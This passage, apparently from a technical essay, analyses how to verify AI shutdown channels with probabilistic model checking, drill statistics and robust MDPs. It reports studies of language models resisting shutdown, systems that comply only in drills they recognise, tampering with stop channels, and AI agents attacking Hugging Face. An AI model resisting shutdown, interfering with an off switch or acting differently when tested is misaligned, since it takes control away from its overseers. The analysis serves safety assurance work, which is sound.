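The program checks the bounds by substituting them into the equations once and confirming that no upper bound rises and no lower bound falls. For `fault`, the equation gives min{0.908, 0.8905} = 0.8905, which is no lower than 0.89. The check establishes that `P>=0.89 [ F "off" ]` is true, and nobody has to trust the solver that produced the numbers.

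The ranks prevent a false proof that shutdown is certain. Without them, every lower bound could be set to 1, including the one for `lost`, and none would go down. The certificate therefore needs a finite rank for every state with a lower bound above zero. Outside the target, a state can have a finite rank only if each of its actions can lead to a state of lower rank. `lost` leads only to itself, so it can't have a finite rank, and its lower bound can't be above zero.

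Certificates computed by ordinary floating-point iteration are usually invalid, because rounding can make a bound fail the check by a tiny amount. Chatterjee and colleagues found that controlling the direction of rounding produces significantly more valid certificates. They can also make each iteration move only part of the way towards the new values, which keeps rounding errors from reversing the movement. Their checker uses exact fractions, and they proved it correct with a proof assistant. Checking certificates also helped them find bugs in their own code.

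Such a certificate covers the MDP that Storm built, so checking it would not reveal a mistake in translating the PRISM file into that MDP. It also covers only one probability or expected cost at a time. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) provides certificates for combinations of requirements, and *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the approach to a much wider class of temporal properties.

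### Solving for a budget

For the query `Pmin=? [ F{"cost"}<=30 "off" ]`, adding the cost counter gives a model with up to 4 × 32 = 128 states. That is small enough to be no problem, but a budget of a million units would give about four million states, and a second budget would multiply the number again.

Storm instead solves a series of problems on the original four states, one for each remaining budget that can occur. A step in `fault` costs 10, so the relevant budgets there are 10, 20 and 30:

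- With 10 left, one step uses up the budget, and the probability of shutdown is 0.
- With 20 left, one step leaves 10, enough for three stop orders if the overseer has noticed. The lowest probability is 0.2 × 0.988 ≈ 0.198.
- With 30 left, the lowest probability is 0.2 × 0.989 + 0.8 × 0.198 ≈ 0.356.

Each problem depends only on the results for smaller budgets, so Storm never has to hold all 128 states at once. Hensel and colleagues say this saves memory and often time. In the running example, every step before the end has a positive cost, so each result follows by substitution. If the cost counted only stop orders, steps in `fault` would have zero cost and the run could stay there without using any budget. Storm would then have to solve equations for each budget, using the methods described above.

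### Large models and simulation

Memory usually limits the size of a model. Storing a transition takes roughly 16 bytes, for its probability and its target. At two transitions per state, as in the board game, 64 gigabytes would hold at most two billion states. A few hundred million is more realistic, since the tool needs memory for other data too. If a modeller describes the state with true-or-false predicates and every combination can occur, 28 predicates already give 268 million states.

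Regular structure can raise this limit greatly. A decision diagram stores repeated patterns only once, and Volk and colleagues used one to represent the 44,954 transitions of their model with 946 nodes. They also removed 95% of the states by merging those that behave identically. Hensel and colleagues describe a method that merges even states with different behaviour and computes lower and upper bounds for the original model. It refines the merger until the bounds are close enough, and it can sometimes handle infinite models.

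Statistical model checking is an alternative when a model is still too large, or exists only as a runnable program. The tool simulates many runs and counts how many satisfy the property. PRISM supports this; Storm did not when Hensel and colleagues described it in 2020. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and about 1.8 million are enough to estimate it to within 0.001, regardless of the number of states.

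Simulation gives an answer with a confidence level instead of a guarantee, and rare failures need enormous numbers of runs. A more serious problem for a shutdown model is that the simulator needs a rule for choosing actions. If it picks `carry_on` or `interfere` at random at every step, the estimated probability of shutdown is about 0.923. The true minimum is 0.899, so a requirement of at least 0.91 would appear to hold even though it fails. Simulation is therefore best suited to Markov chains, or to MDPs for which someone has already found the policy of interest. If there is no deadline, it also needs a way to detect runs that will never reach the target.

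### When the system can't see the state

The calculations so far let the policy depend on the exact state. Hensel and colleagues warn that this can make the results too pessimistic. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) fixes this by grouping states that look the same to the decision-maker and requiring the policy to depend only on what the decision-maker has observed.

Such a policy has to use a belief, which gives a probability for each state the system might be in. Suppose a system in the running example can't tell whether the overseer has noticed it. After one step of carrying on, it is in `fault` with probability 0.8 and in `alarm` with probability 0.2. If it is still running after a second step, the probabilities are 0.780 for `fault`, 0.217 for `alarm` and 0.002 for `lost`. Every further step can produce a new belief, so a model with four states can have infinitely many beliefs.

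No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether the probability of an event stays below a threshold under all policies. Storm explores some of the possible beliefs and reports a lower and an upper bound on the event's maximum probability. These bounds settle the question unless the threshold lies between them, in which case more exploration may or may not settle it. If the event only counts within a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable because a finite model has finitely many histories of that length, though there may be far too many to check.

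Hidden information often makes little difference. In a version of the board game where someone secretly removes fruit before the start, Volk and colleagues found a highest winning probability of 0.660, compared with 0.666 for players who could see everything. In the running example, hidden information makes no difference, provided that `interfere` has no effect in `alarm`. With no deadline, the worst policy is then to interfere all the time, which requires no information about the state.

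### Arbitrary agents and Nayebi's bound

A harder limit applies if the system can be any program. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no algorithm can take any agent, including one that an attacker has modified, and decide whether it will ever violate corrigibility. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown and doesn't interfere with the off switch. For any program, one can build an agent that commits a violation if the program eventually halts and otherwise does nothing. A verifier that worked on every such agent would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

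The proof requires an unrestricted class of agents and unlimited time. It doesn't apply to a finite MDP, where a graph search can decide whether the system can ever reach `lost`. But it still matters when modeling the real system, because no general procedure can confirm that a finite model includes everything an arbitrary program might do.

Nayebi then limits the verifier to H steps, where H grows at most polynomially with the size of the agent and its environment. He argues that a randomised algorithm can certify safety over that horizon in polynomial time without revealing private details of the agent. The algorithm, a form of statistical model checking, simulates the agent repeatedly, adds noise for privacy, and accepts the agent if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4.

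This test is weaker than the definition it is supposed to check. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one whose probability of a violation within H steps is exactly 0, yet an agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would usually pass. Lowering the cut-off would help, but no fixed number of runs can distinguish a probability of 0 from a sufficiently small positive one.

He also gives a failure bound for agents that designers build to be corrigible. Such an agent maximises a weighted sum of five goals: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights fall in that order, and agents that it creates inherit the same goals. A failure means that in some round the agent acts or shuts itself off without waiting for approval, lies, or does something irreversible. Over T rounds,

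Pr(failure) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) · C · (1 + γ⁻¹ + … + γ^−(T−1))

Here γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, by which the agent values each round less than the one before. ε_model is the largest error in the learned reward in any round, and ε_ctrl is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. C depends on three safety margins, which measure how strongly the weights favour deference, honesty and caution within a single round. Nayebi assumes that each margin is larger than ε₀ = 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the largest possible reward in a round, so later rewards can't outweigh a violation now. He also assumes that an off command always works, so the bound doesn't cover failures of the command itself.

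The condition on the margins is very restrictive because it can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent must value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. This limit follows because the margin for caution is smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while B is more than four times that weight, since three other goals weigh more. Nayebi's appendix gives a limit of up to 1/3 and suggests capping the rewards for higher values of γ, but capping them would also shrink the margins.

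The bound also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With γ = 0.05 and five rounds, the last factor is 168,421. The bound then guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.01 only if the product of the other two factors is below 0.00000006, and each additional round lowers this limit by a factor of about twenty.

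## Where the probabilities come from

PRISM and Storm take the probabilities in the model file as given, and those in the running example are invented. For a real channel, someone would have to find values for these events:

| Number | Event in one step | Where a value could come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | The overseer notices a system that carries on | Operating logs, incident records |
| 0.5 | The overseer notices tampering | Staged attacks |
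| 0.05 | Tampering breaks the channel | Staged attacks, expert judgement |
| 0.9 | A stop order works | Drills, failure records |
| 0.09 | A stop order fails harmlessly | Drills, failure records |
| 0.01 | A stop order leads to `lost` | Drills, failure records, expert judgement |

The table has no row for how often the system interferes, because the model doesn't assign a probability to that choice. Behavioural tests of AI models mostly measure this frequency, so they are of limited use here. The costs of 10 and 3 per step also need a source, and operating logs can supply them if they record the harm done before and after an alarm.

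### Failure records of engineered parts

The closest industrial precedent for a shutdown channel is the emergency shutdown system of an oil platform or a chemical plant. Sensors detect a dangerous condition, and a controller stops the process by closing a valve. The valve may stay open for months before anyone needs it, so operators close it at regular intervals to check that it still works. Kriescher (2025), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, considers both an effective test and a suitable interval essential to safe operation.

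The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose standards govern such systems, recommends measuring them by their average probability of failure on demand. *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes* defines this as the average probability that the system can't perform its function when needed.

Suppose a valve fails unnoticed at a constant rate λ, and operators test it after every interval τ and repair any failure they find. A failure stays hidden for half an interval on average, so the valve is out of action about λτ/2 of the time. With an average of one failure every 50 years, this fraction is 0.01 for yearly tests and about 0.0008 for monthly tests.

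A stop order can fail unnoticed in the same way, for instance because a password has expired. The fixed 0.9 in the running example does not account for the time since the last test. Using the average probability of a hidden failure is appropriate only if emergencies come at random times. A system that knows the test schedule can wait until just before the next test, when the probability is about λτ, twice the average. This higher value is safer to use for a channel that may face deliberate resistance.

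Building a usable record takes a lot of work, as Norway's offshore industry shows. *Risk Level Project in Norwegian Oil and Gas* (Vinnem, 2025) describes a project that has published yearly reports since 2001. Oil companies and rig owners submit the data, some of which they are required to provide. Even so, Havtil, the Norwegian regulator, found in the 2025 data that the performance of safety barriers still varied significantly between facilities, so an industry average may be wrong for any one platform. There seems to be no comparable public record of failed stop orders for AI systems.

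Records can supply probabilities for parts that many organisations have used for years, such as power switches, network links and process managers. They can't supply the 0.05 for successful tampering, because these parts don't look for ways to prevent a shutdown, as an AI might. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a Markov model combining such records usually assumes that control passes between the software's parts as the designer planned, so it leaves out failures caused by a mistake in the plan.

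### Shutdown drills

In a drill, the overseer sends stop orders to a running system as if there were an alarm, and records whether it goes off. If each drill fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n drills in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is at most some limit, the overseer needs enough drills that a channel exactly at the limit would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

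(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly 3/p.

| Highest acceptable failure probability | Drills without a failure | Time at one drill a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 10 months |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 82 years |

In the running example, shutdown from `alarm` fails with probability 1/91, slightly above 0.01. At that failure rate, 299 drills would all succeed about 4% of the time.

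A good channel can also fail this test. A channel with a failure probability of 0.005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 drills without a failure. Even with a failure probability of 0.001, a channel has a 26% chance of at least one failure. If the plan allows one failure, the overseer needs 473 drills to make the same claim.

An overseer has to choose the number of drills and the number of permitted failures before the drills start. If the overseer started with the plan for 299 drills and switched to the plan for 473 after seeing a failure, a channel that fails with probability 0.01 would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

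Repairs raise a similar problem. If a drill fails and an engineer fixes the cause, the earlier successes came from a channel that has since changed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit. The cautious course is to restart the count of successful drills from zero.

Drills are easy to repeat in software. If a drill on an isolated copy takes one minute, 29,956 of them take three weeks. But the formula assumes independent trials, and thousands of drills under identical conditions mostly repeat the same trial. An order that works on an idle machine may fail on an overloaded one or during a network outage. The drills therefore have to vary as real emergencies would, which requires knowing how real emergencies vary.

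Drills also don't test detection, the first half of the channel, if the overseer knows about them beforehand. To measure the 0.2 for detection, someone has to plant a harmless fault without telling the overseer and time how long the overseer takes to notice it.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Each tenfold improvement in reliability takes ten times as many drills to demonstrate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) apply this reasoning to software on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls. They consider a system that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years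 on average.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They consider an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the observer should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to the program running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has only a 50% chance, by this estimate, of running another 1,000 hours without one.

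Finding and removing faults doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

A shutdown channel can be tested faster than aircraft controls because it has to work only when someone needs it, perhaps a few times a year, whereas the controls must work many times a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. They set this case aside because real-time systems are rarely so slow, but a shutdown channel can be. Automated drills under realistic conditions can therefore support a required success probability such as 0.99 or 0.999 per shutdown. They can't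 support a failure probability of one in a billion, which someone might reasonably demand if a single failed shutdown would be a catastrophe.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant stop mechanisms gets around this limit only if the mechanisms fail independently. If 299 drills support a failure probability of at most 0.01 for each of two mechanisms, independence would put the probability that both fail at no more than 0.0001. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Tests also could not confirm independence at high reliability, because testers would have to wait for joint failures, which are even rarer than individual ones.

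*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that very high confidence also requires a thorough understanding of how the critical components work internally. This is a good reason to keep the stop mechanism simple and separate from the AI system, since an overseer can thoroughly understand a relay that cuts the power, but nobody has that understanding of a large language model.

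### Behavioural tests of models

Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and a shutdown warning, and counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad calls the experiment the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Besides the two instructions that lowered Grok 4's resistance rate to 72% and 2%, the experimenters tried one of intermediate strength, which told the model that shutdown took precedence over the current task. With that instruction, the rate was 67%.

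Under this counting rule, the measured rate is the probability that a model tries to resist multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds. A rate of 0.9 means both are at least 0.9. A rate of 0.02 could mean the model hardly ever tries, or that it tries every time and nearly always fails. The running example needs the probability that an attempt succeeds, which it sets at 0.05 per step. That value depends on how well the real channel is protected, so a figure from another environment can't replace it.

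Thorstad gives four reasons for not reading the study as evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. No model in it was doing anything seriously harmful. It is one study of one task. The resistance that persisted after an instruction to comply came largely from one of the thirteen models. Clearer instructions could remove even that resistance.

The point about harm matters less for a shutdown channel than for Thorstad's argument, because an overseer wants to stop ordinary misbehaviour as well as catastrophes. The point about a single task is sound, and it applies to anyone using the rates in a probabilistic model. The third point is right about the runs with an instruction to comply, but without one, the three most capable models each resisted in most runs. Three models are too few to show whether capability is the cause, but if it is, the other ten are a poor guide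 to later systems.

The evidence for clearer instructions comes from *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025). Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the models were told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. That reason should not have stopped a system that valued its own survival from resisting, so the result favours confusion over self-preservation as the explanation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their instructions are robust. They consider it plausible that resistance would return in a modified environment, or appear occasionally in a larger sample. The drill calculation supports their caution, since 100 runs without resistance are still compatible with a rate of 3%.

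A small replication published by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, found that another model, o4-mini, resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs, although the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 23%, and it applies only to that model, prompt and task.

These tests are good at showing that an action belongs in the model. One confirmed case of resistance is enough reason to include `interfere` or `refuse` among the system's choices. Even a thousand runs without resistance would not be enough reason to remove these actions, because the worst-case calculation has to cover anything the system could do, including actions that never appeared in the tests.

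To estimate the 0.05 and the 0.5, the overseer needs a different test, in which people or an AI system attack a copy of the channel. Every run then contains an attempt, and the experimenters can count how many attempts succeed and how many the overseer notices. The results apply only to those attackers, and a more capable system might succeed more often, so the measured success rate is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

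### Operating logs

ProbGuard learns its Markov chain from logs of an agent's past runs. In the simplest version, it estimates the probability of moving from one state to another by dividing the number of times the second state followed the first by the number of visits to the first.

Plain division has a dangerous side effect. Suppose that a log contains 100 stop orders, of which 91 worked, 9 failed harmlessly and none led to `lost`. The estimated probability of `lost` is then zero, and a model checker will conclude that repeated orders always succeed in the end. To avoid this, ProbGuard adds a small constant α to the count of every transition that a human expert considers possible, a method known as Laplace smoothing. If n is the number of visits to a state, c the number of times a given transition followed, and k the number of possible transitions, the estimate is

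(c + α) / (n + kα)

Wang and colleagues set α to 1. In the example, `lost` then has probability 1/103, or about 0.0097, and the probability of eventual shutdown from `alarm` is 92/93 ≈ 0.989. With α = 0.1, the shutdown probability would be 0.999. A requirement of at least 0.99 therefore fails with α = 1 and passes with α = 0.1 on the same log. When nobody has observed the critical event, its estimated probability comes mostly from the smoothing constant.

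Wang and colleagues also calculate how many runs are needed to learn a chain whose computed probability of staying safe is, with 95% confidence, within 0.1 of the true one. With plain frequencies, this takes between 185 and 1,016 runs. With smoothing, which supports a stronger guarantee covering many properties at once, it takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs for household tasks and an impractical number for driving.

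Driving is harder because the car has a more than 99.9% probability of staying in the same abstract state in each control cycle. Changes of state are so rare that small errors in their probabilities can produce large errors in the final result. A shutdown channel logged once a second would have the same problem, since its state would rarely change from one second to the next.

A requirement of 0.99 allows a failure probability of 0.01, and an error of 0.1 is also ten times that. Reducing the error to 0.01 would raise the lower figure from 185 to about 18,500, the same number needed to estimate a single probability by simulation.

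The experiments used only 30 runs per scenario, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is well below what their own bound requires. In seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a violation or collision, the monitor still gave a warning beforehand every time. With the alarm set to sound when the probability of staying safe fell below 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe runs, and the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios. The false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. In the household tasks, the strictest setting, which halts the agent, cut task completion from 59.38% to 10.42%.

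A monitor can work with rough probabilities as long as riskier states get lower values, but checking `P>=0.99` requires the value itself to be accurate. ProbGuard's success as a monitor therefore doesn't show that its chains are accurate enough for verification. The evidence is also thin. Dantas and colleagues, whose survey includes ProbGuard, rate the certainty of seven of their nine main claims as very low because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

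Incident reports are another kind of log, and they bear on detection, the slowest part of many channels. One example is OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026). Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out. A shutdown deadline of one week from the start of the misbehaviour would have passed before OpenAI, the overseer, knew which system to stop.

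In the running example, the overseer takes five steps on average to notice a system that carries on, so an average delay of nine days would make each step almost two days long. But the nine days come from a single observation. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, that observation is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from two and a half days to almost a year. Known incidents may also understate the average, because undiscovered cases are missing from the record. To get a better figure, an overseer has to plant faults and measure how long it takes to discover them.

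### When a measured rate doesn't transfer

Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict its reliability in another. For AI systems, a measured rate can be wrong in use for further reasons.

Developers replace their models often. If an overseer runs one drill a day and a new model arrives every two months, each model goes through about 60 drills. Even if none of them fails, 60 drills support only the claim that the failure probability is at most about 0.05. Drills with the old model remain valid for the new one if the stop order cuts the power, but the count has to restart if the order is a message that the model reads and obeys.

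How often Grok 4 resisted shutdown depended heavily on the prompt, and prompts vary between deployments. A drill that uses the developer's carefully worded stop instruction therefore provides little evidence about a customer's deployment in which other instructions compete with the instruction to stop.

The system may also recognise a test. Let r be the fraction of drills that it recognises, and suppose that it always complies in those. Let q be its failure probability when it believes that the shutdown is real. A drill then fails with probability (1 − r)q. After 299 drills without a failure, the overseer can conclude that (1 − r)q is at most 0.01, which means

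q ≤ 0.01 / (1 − r)

If the system recognises nine drills out of ten (r = 0.9), the bound on q is 0.1. If it recognises 99 out of 100, the bound is 1, so the drills establish nothing about real shutdowns. With r = 0.9, restoring the original bound of 0.01 takes 2,995 drills, and in practice the overseer doesn't know r. It is better to make drills indistinguishable from real shutdowns, or to use a stop mechanism that works regardless of what the system believes, than to run more drills of the same kind.

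Logs from real operation avoid the problem of artificial tests but have a similar weakness. A system that resists shutdown only when it expects to succeed may run for years without a good opportunity, and its logs would show no resistance. The model requires the probability that the system resists when it does have a good opportunity, which those logs don't measure.

### Expert judgement

Some probabilities have no data to support them, such as the chance that a system more capable than any existing one could break the channel. The modeller has to ask people to estimate these, and their estimates are easier to assess when expressed as an equivalent amount of testing.

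Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that a stop mechanism fails at most once in a thousand attempts. In a standard Bayesian calculation (with a beta distribution whose first parameter is 1), that belief carries about as much weight as 2,995 drills without a failure. If the overseer then runs 299 real drills and all succeed, the engineer should be 96% sure. If one fails, the engineer should still be 84% sure. Someone with no prior opinion would be only 26% sure of the same claim after 299 successes. Because the engineer's opinion outweighs the drills, it is fair to ask what experience justifies treating that opinion as equal to 2,995 drills.

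A common source for these probabilities is a good track record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n previous uses. An observer who starts with no opinion should give the next use a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. After ten successful shutdown channels from the same team, the observer should therefore be 11/12, or about 92%, confident that the eleventh will be adequate. Even this figure assumes that the eleventh resembles the other ten, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

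Experts are more useful for questions about the model's structure than for estimating small probabilities. An engineer who knows the network may identify a way into `lost` that the model omits, or explain why two monitors would miss the same thing. For the 0.05, the modeller can ask several experts for the highest value they consider credible and their reasons, then use the whole range of answers in the calculation instead of their average.

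## Testing the verdict against errors in the model

From `alarm`, the probability that the overseer eventually stops the system depends on two numbers. If each stop order works with probability o and leads to `lost` with probability l, then

P(off) = o / (o + l)

Harmless failures drop out of the formula because they only lead to another order. With o = 0.9, the result reaches 0.99 only if l is at most 0.9/99, or about 0.00909. In the running example, l is 0.01, which exceeds that limit by less than one lost system per thousand orders.

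Suppose the overseer knows only that l lies between 0.005 and 0.02, with the probability of a harmless failure adjusted so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The result then ranges from 0.994 down to 0.978. Thresholds of 0.98 and 0.99 both fall inside that range, so either requirement could hold or fail. PRISM would still print true or false for each, because the model file contains a single value of l.

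The estimate of l needs more care than the estimate of o. Only the ratio of l to o affects the result, so halving o to 0.45 lowers the result exactly as much as doubling l to 0.02. An engineer would soon notice that half of all stop orders fail, but could easily mistake a loss rate of 0.02 for 0.01.

From `fault`, with no deadline, the worst policy is to interfere at every step. Let d be the probability that the overseer notices the tampering in a given step, and b the probability that the tampering breaks the channel. The lowest probability of shutdown is then

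Pmin = d / (d + b) × o / (o + l)

With the values in the example, this is 0.899, which meets a threshold of 0.89. The check fails if b is above 0.0556 instead of the assumed 0.05. Even if staged attacks succeeded exactly 5% of the time, an overseer would need more than 4,000 of them to rule out a b of 0.0556 with 95% confidence.

### Leaving the numbers open

Instead of guessing an uncertain number, a modeller can put a symbol in its place:

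```
const double o;
const double l;

[stop] s=1 -> o:(s'=2) + 1-o-l:(s'=1) + l:(s'=3);
```

This makes the model parametric, and Storm can compute the answer to a query as a formula in o and l. From `alarm`, that formula is the fraction above. Such formulas grow quickly. Volk and colleagues report that the formula for a simplified version of their board game, with 90 states, is already very large.

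Storm can also analyze whole ranges of parameter values without computing the formula. It can search for values that satisfy a requirement, verify that every value in a region satisfies it, or divide the possible values into regions that pass and regions that fail. For a threshold of 0.99 from `alarm`, the dividing line is l = o/99. Storm can check whether the result always rises or always falls as a parameter grows. If this holds for each parameter, the highest and lowest results lie at corners of the region. Here the result rises with o and falls with l, so if o is between 0.85 and 0.95 and l is between 0.005 and 0.02, the lowest result is 0.85/0.87 ≈ 0.977.

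According to the tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), researchers studying parametric MDPs usually check whether some choice of parameter values makes every policy meet the requirement. That suits a designer who can set the values, for instance by buying a better monitor, but an overseer who merely doesn't know them needs the requirement to hold for all plausible values.

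### Intervals and the robust value

An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value. The intervals below are invented, as are the estimates they surround. The last column shows the combination of probabilities within these intervals that makes shutdown least likely.

| State and action | Next state | Estimate | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
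| `alarm`, `stop` | `off` | 0.9 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.85 |
| | `alarm` | 0.09 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.13 |
| | `lost` | 0.01 | 0.005–0.02 | 0.02 |
| `fault`, `interfere` | `alarm` | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4 |
| | `fault` | 0.45 | 0.3–0.58 | 0.5 |
| | `lost` | 0.05 | 0.02–0.1 | 0.1 |
| `fault`, `carry_on` | `alarm` | 0.2 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1 |
| | `fault` | 0.8 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.9 |

To find the robust value, which is the worst result over all the models that the intervals allow, the tool adds one operation to ordinary value iteration. Let v(t) be the current value of state t, and U(s, a) the set of probability distributions that the intervals permit for action a in state s. For the lowest probability of shutdown, each round computes

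new v(s) = min over a { min over P in U(s, a) { Σ P(t) · v(t) } }

Suilen and colleagues describe a quick way to solve the inner minimum. The tool assigns every next state its lower bound, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the state of lowest value and moving to the next lowest whenever a state reaches its upper bound. For `stop`, the lower bounds add up to 0.885, which leaves 0.115. The tool assigns 0.015 of this to `lost`, which then reaches its upper bound of 0.02, and the other 0.1 to `alarm`.

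The robust value from `alarm` is 0.977. From `fault` it is 0.4/0.5 × 0.977 ≈ 0.782, well below the 0.899 that the point estimates gave. With the most favourable probabilities, Pmin from `fault` would be 0.963. With a deadline of five steps, the results range from 0.325 at worst to 0.751 at best. This range is wide mainly because the overseer may take much longer to notice a system that carries on, a delay that does not affect the probability of eventual shutdown.

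For a query without a deadline, the result is the same whether each unknown probability stays fixed during a run or varies within its interval. The result does depend on whether the probabilities are chosen to favour the policy, as in Storm's cooperative setting, or to work against it, as in the robust setting. Volk and colleagues illustrate this with their board game, where the players want to maximise their chance of winning. They replaced the probability of 1/6 for each face of the die with an interval from 5/36 to 7/36. The highest winning probability fell from 0.631 to 0.432 in the robust setting and rose to 0.796 in the cooperative one. This shift in the die's probabilities mattered much more than how well the players played. Although it is at most 1/36 per face, its effect is large because a game lasts over 20 rounds on average and the bias applies in every round.

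The "robust" setting can give false assurance about a shutdown requirement. In the query `Pmin=? [ F "off" ]`, the system's policy minimises the probability of shutdown. The robust setting uses the transition probabilities that are worst for that policy, which makes shutdown more likely. It returns 0.963, so a threshold of 0.89 seems safe. The overseer needs the cooperative setting, which uses the probabilities that most help the policy avoid shutdown and returns 0.782, below the threshold. The robust setting is correct when the overseer makes the choices and the query computes Pmax.

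Uncertainty can also change what the overseer should do. Without a deadline, repeated stop orders (0.989) were better than cutting the power (0.97). But if the loss probability of an order could be as high as 0.04, orders guarantee only 0.9/0.94 ≈ 0.957, and the overseer should cut the power at once. Cutting the power becomes the better choice when the loss probability could exceed about 0.028. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to models of this kind, with guarantees that hold against both the opposing player and the worst probabilities within the intervals.

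Separate intervals can be too pessimistic when the unknown numbers are linked. Suppose a machine runs one of two remote-control programs, and the overseer doesn't know which. With the older program, tampering breaks the channel with probability 0.1, and a stop order loses the system with probability 0.005. With the newer one, both probabilities are 0.02. All other values are as in the original example. Pmin from `fault` is 0.829 for the older program and 0.941 for the newer one. Intervals covering both programs give 0.815, because they also allow a machine that combines the older program's 0.1 with the newer one's 0.02. Checking the two models separately avoids this. Suilen and colleagues call such a set of complete models a multi-environment MDP. Finding one overseer policy that works well in every environment is harder, because that policy may need memory and random choices.

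### A certificate computed from logs

Baheri and Wei, who reduce an agent's transcript to a few predicates, derive the intervals from logs. They place a filter between the agent and its tools. In each abstract state, the filter permits only certain types of action, which always include a halt. The certificate is an upper bound on the probability that any agent behind the filter reaches an unsafe state within T steps.

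It rests on four assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the current predicates and the action.
- Harm is irreversible, so the agent never leaves an unsafe state.
- A halt always works and is always safe.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent acts.

The method also requires a list of the possible next states for every combination of state and action, which Baheri and Wei call a row. The list may include states that never follow, but leaving out one that can follow invalidates the guarantee.

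Before looking at the logs, the user fixes the number of observations n₀ to use for each row. The method takes exactly the first n₀ and discards the rest. This is necessary because logs are not a random sample. Earlier outcomes influence which rows an agent visits later, so the number of visits is itself correlated with the outcomes. If a row has fewer than n₀ observations, the method treats its probabilities as completely unknown. For the other rows, it computes a confidence radius

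β = √( (2/n₀) · ln( (2^k − 2) · R / δ ) )

where k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of rows with more than one possible next state, and 1 − δ is the desired confidence. With that confidence, the true probabilities of every row differ from the observed frequencies by at most β, summed over the next states. Robust value iteration then assumes the worst within this radius. It moves probability of up to β/2 from the safest next states to the most dangerous ones.

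The theorem states that, with confidence 1 − δ, the computed value is at least as high as the true risk for every agent that respects the filter. The operator can therefore replace the language model without computing a new certificate, and can use the same logs to design and certify the filter.

The running example has three rows (`carry_on`, `interfere` and `stop`), and a stop order has three possible outcomes, so β is √(11.77/n₀) for 95% confidence. If the observed frequencies of those outcomes are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, then in the worst case probability β/2 moves from `off` to `lost`, and the guaranteed probability of shutdown from `alarm` is (0.9 − β/2)/0.91.

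| Stop orders observed | β | Worst loss probability per order | Guaranteed probability of `off` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.108 | 0.064 | 0.929 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.970 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.983 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.987 |

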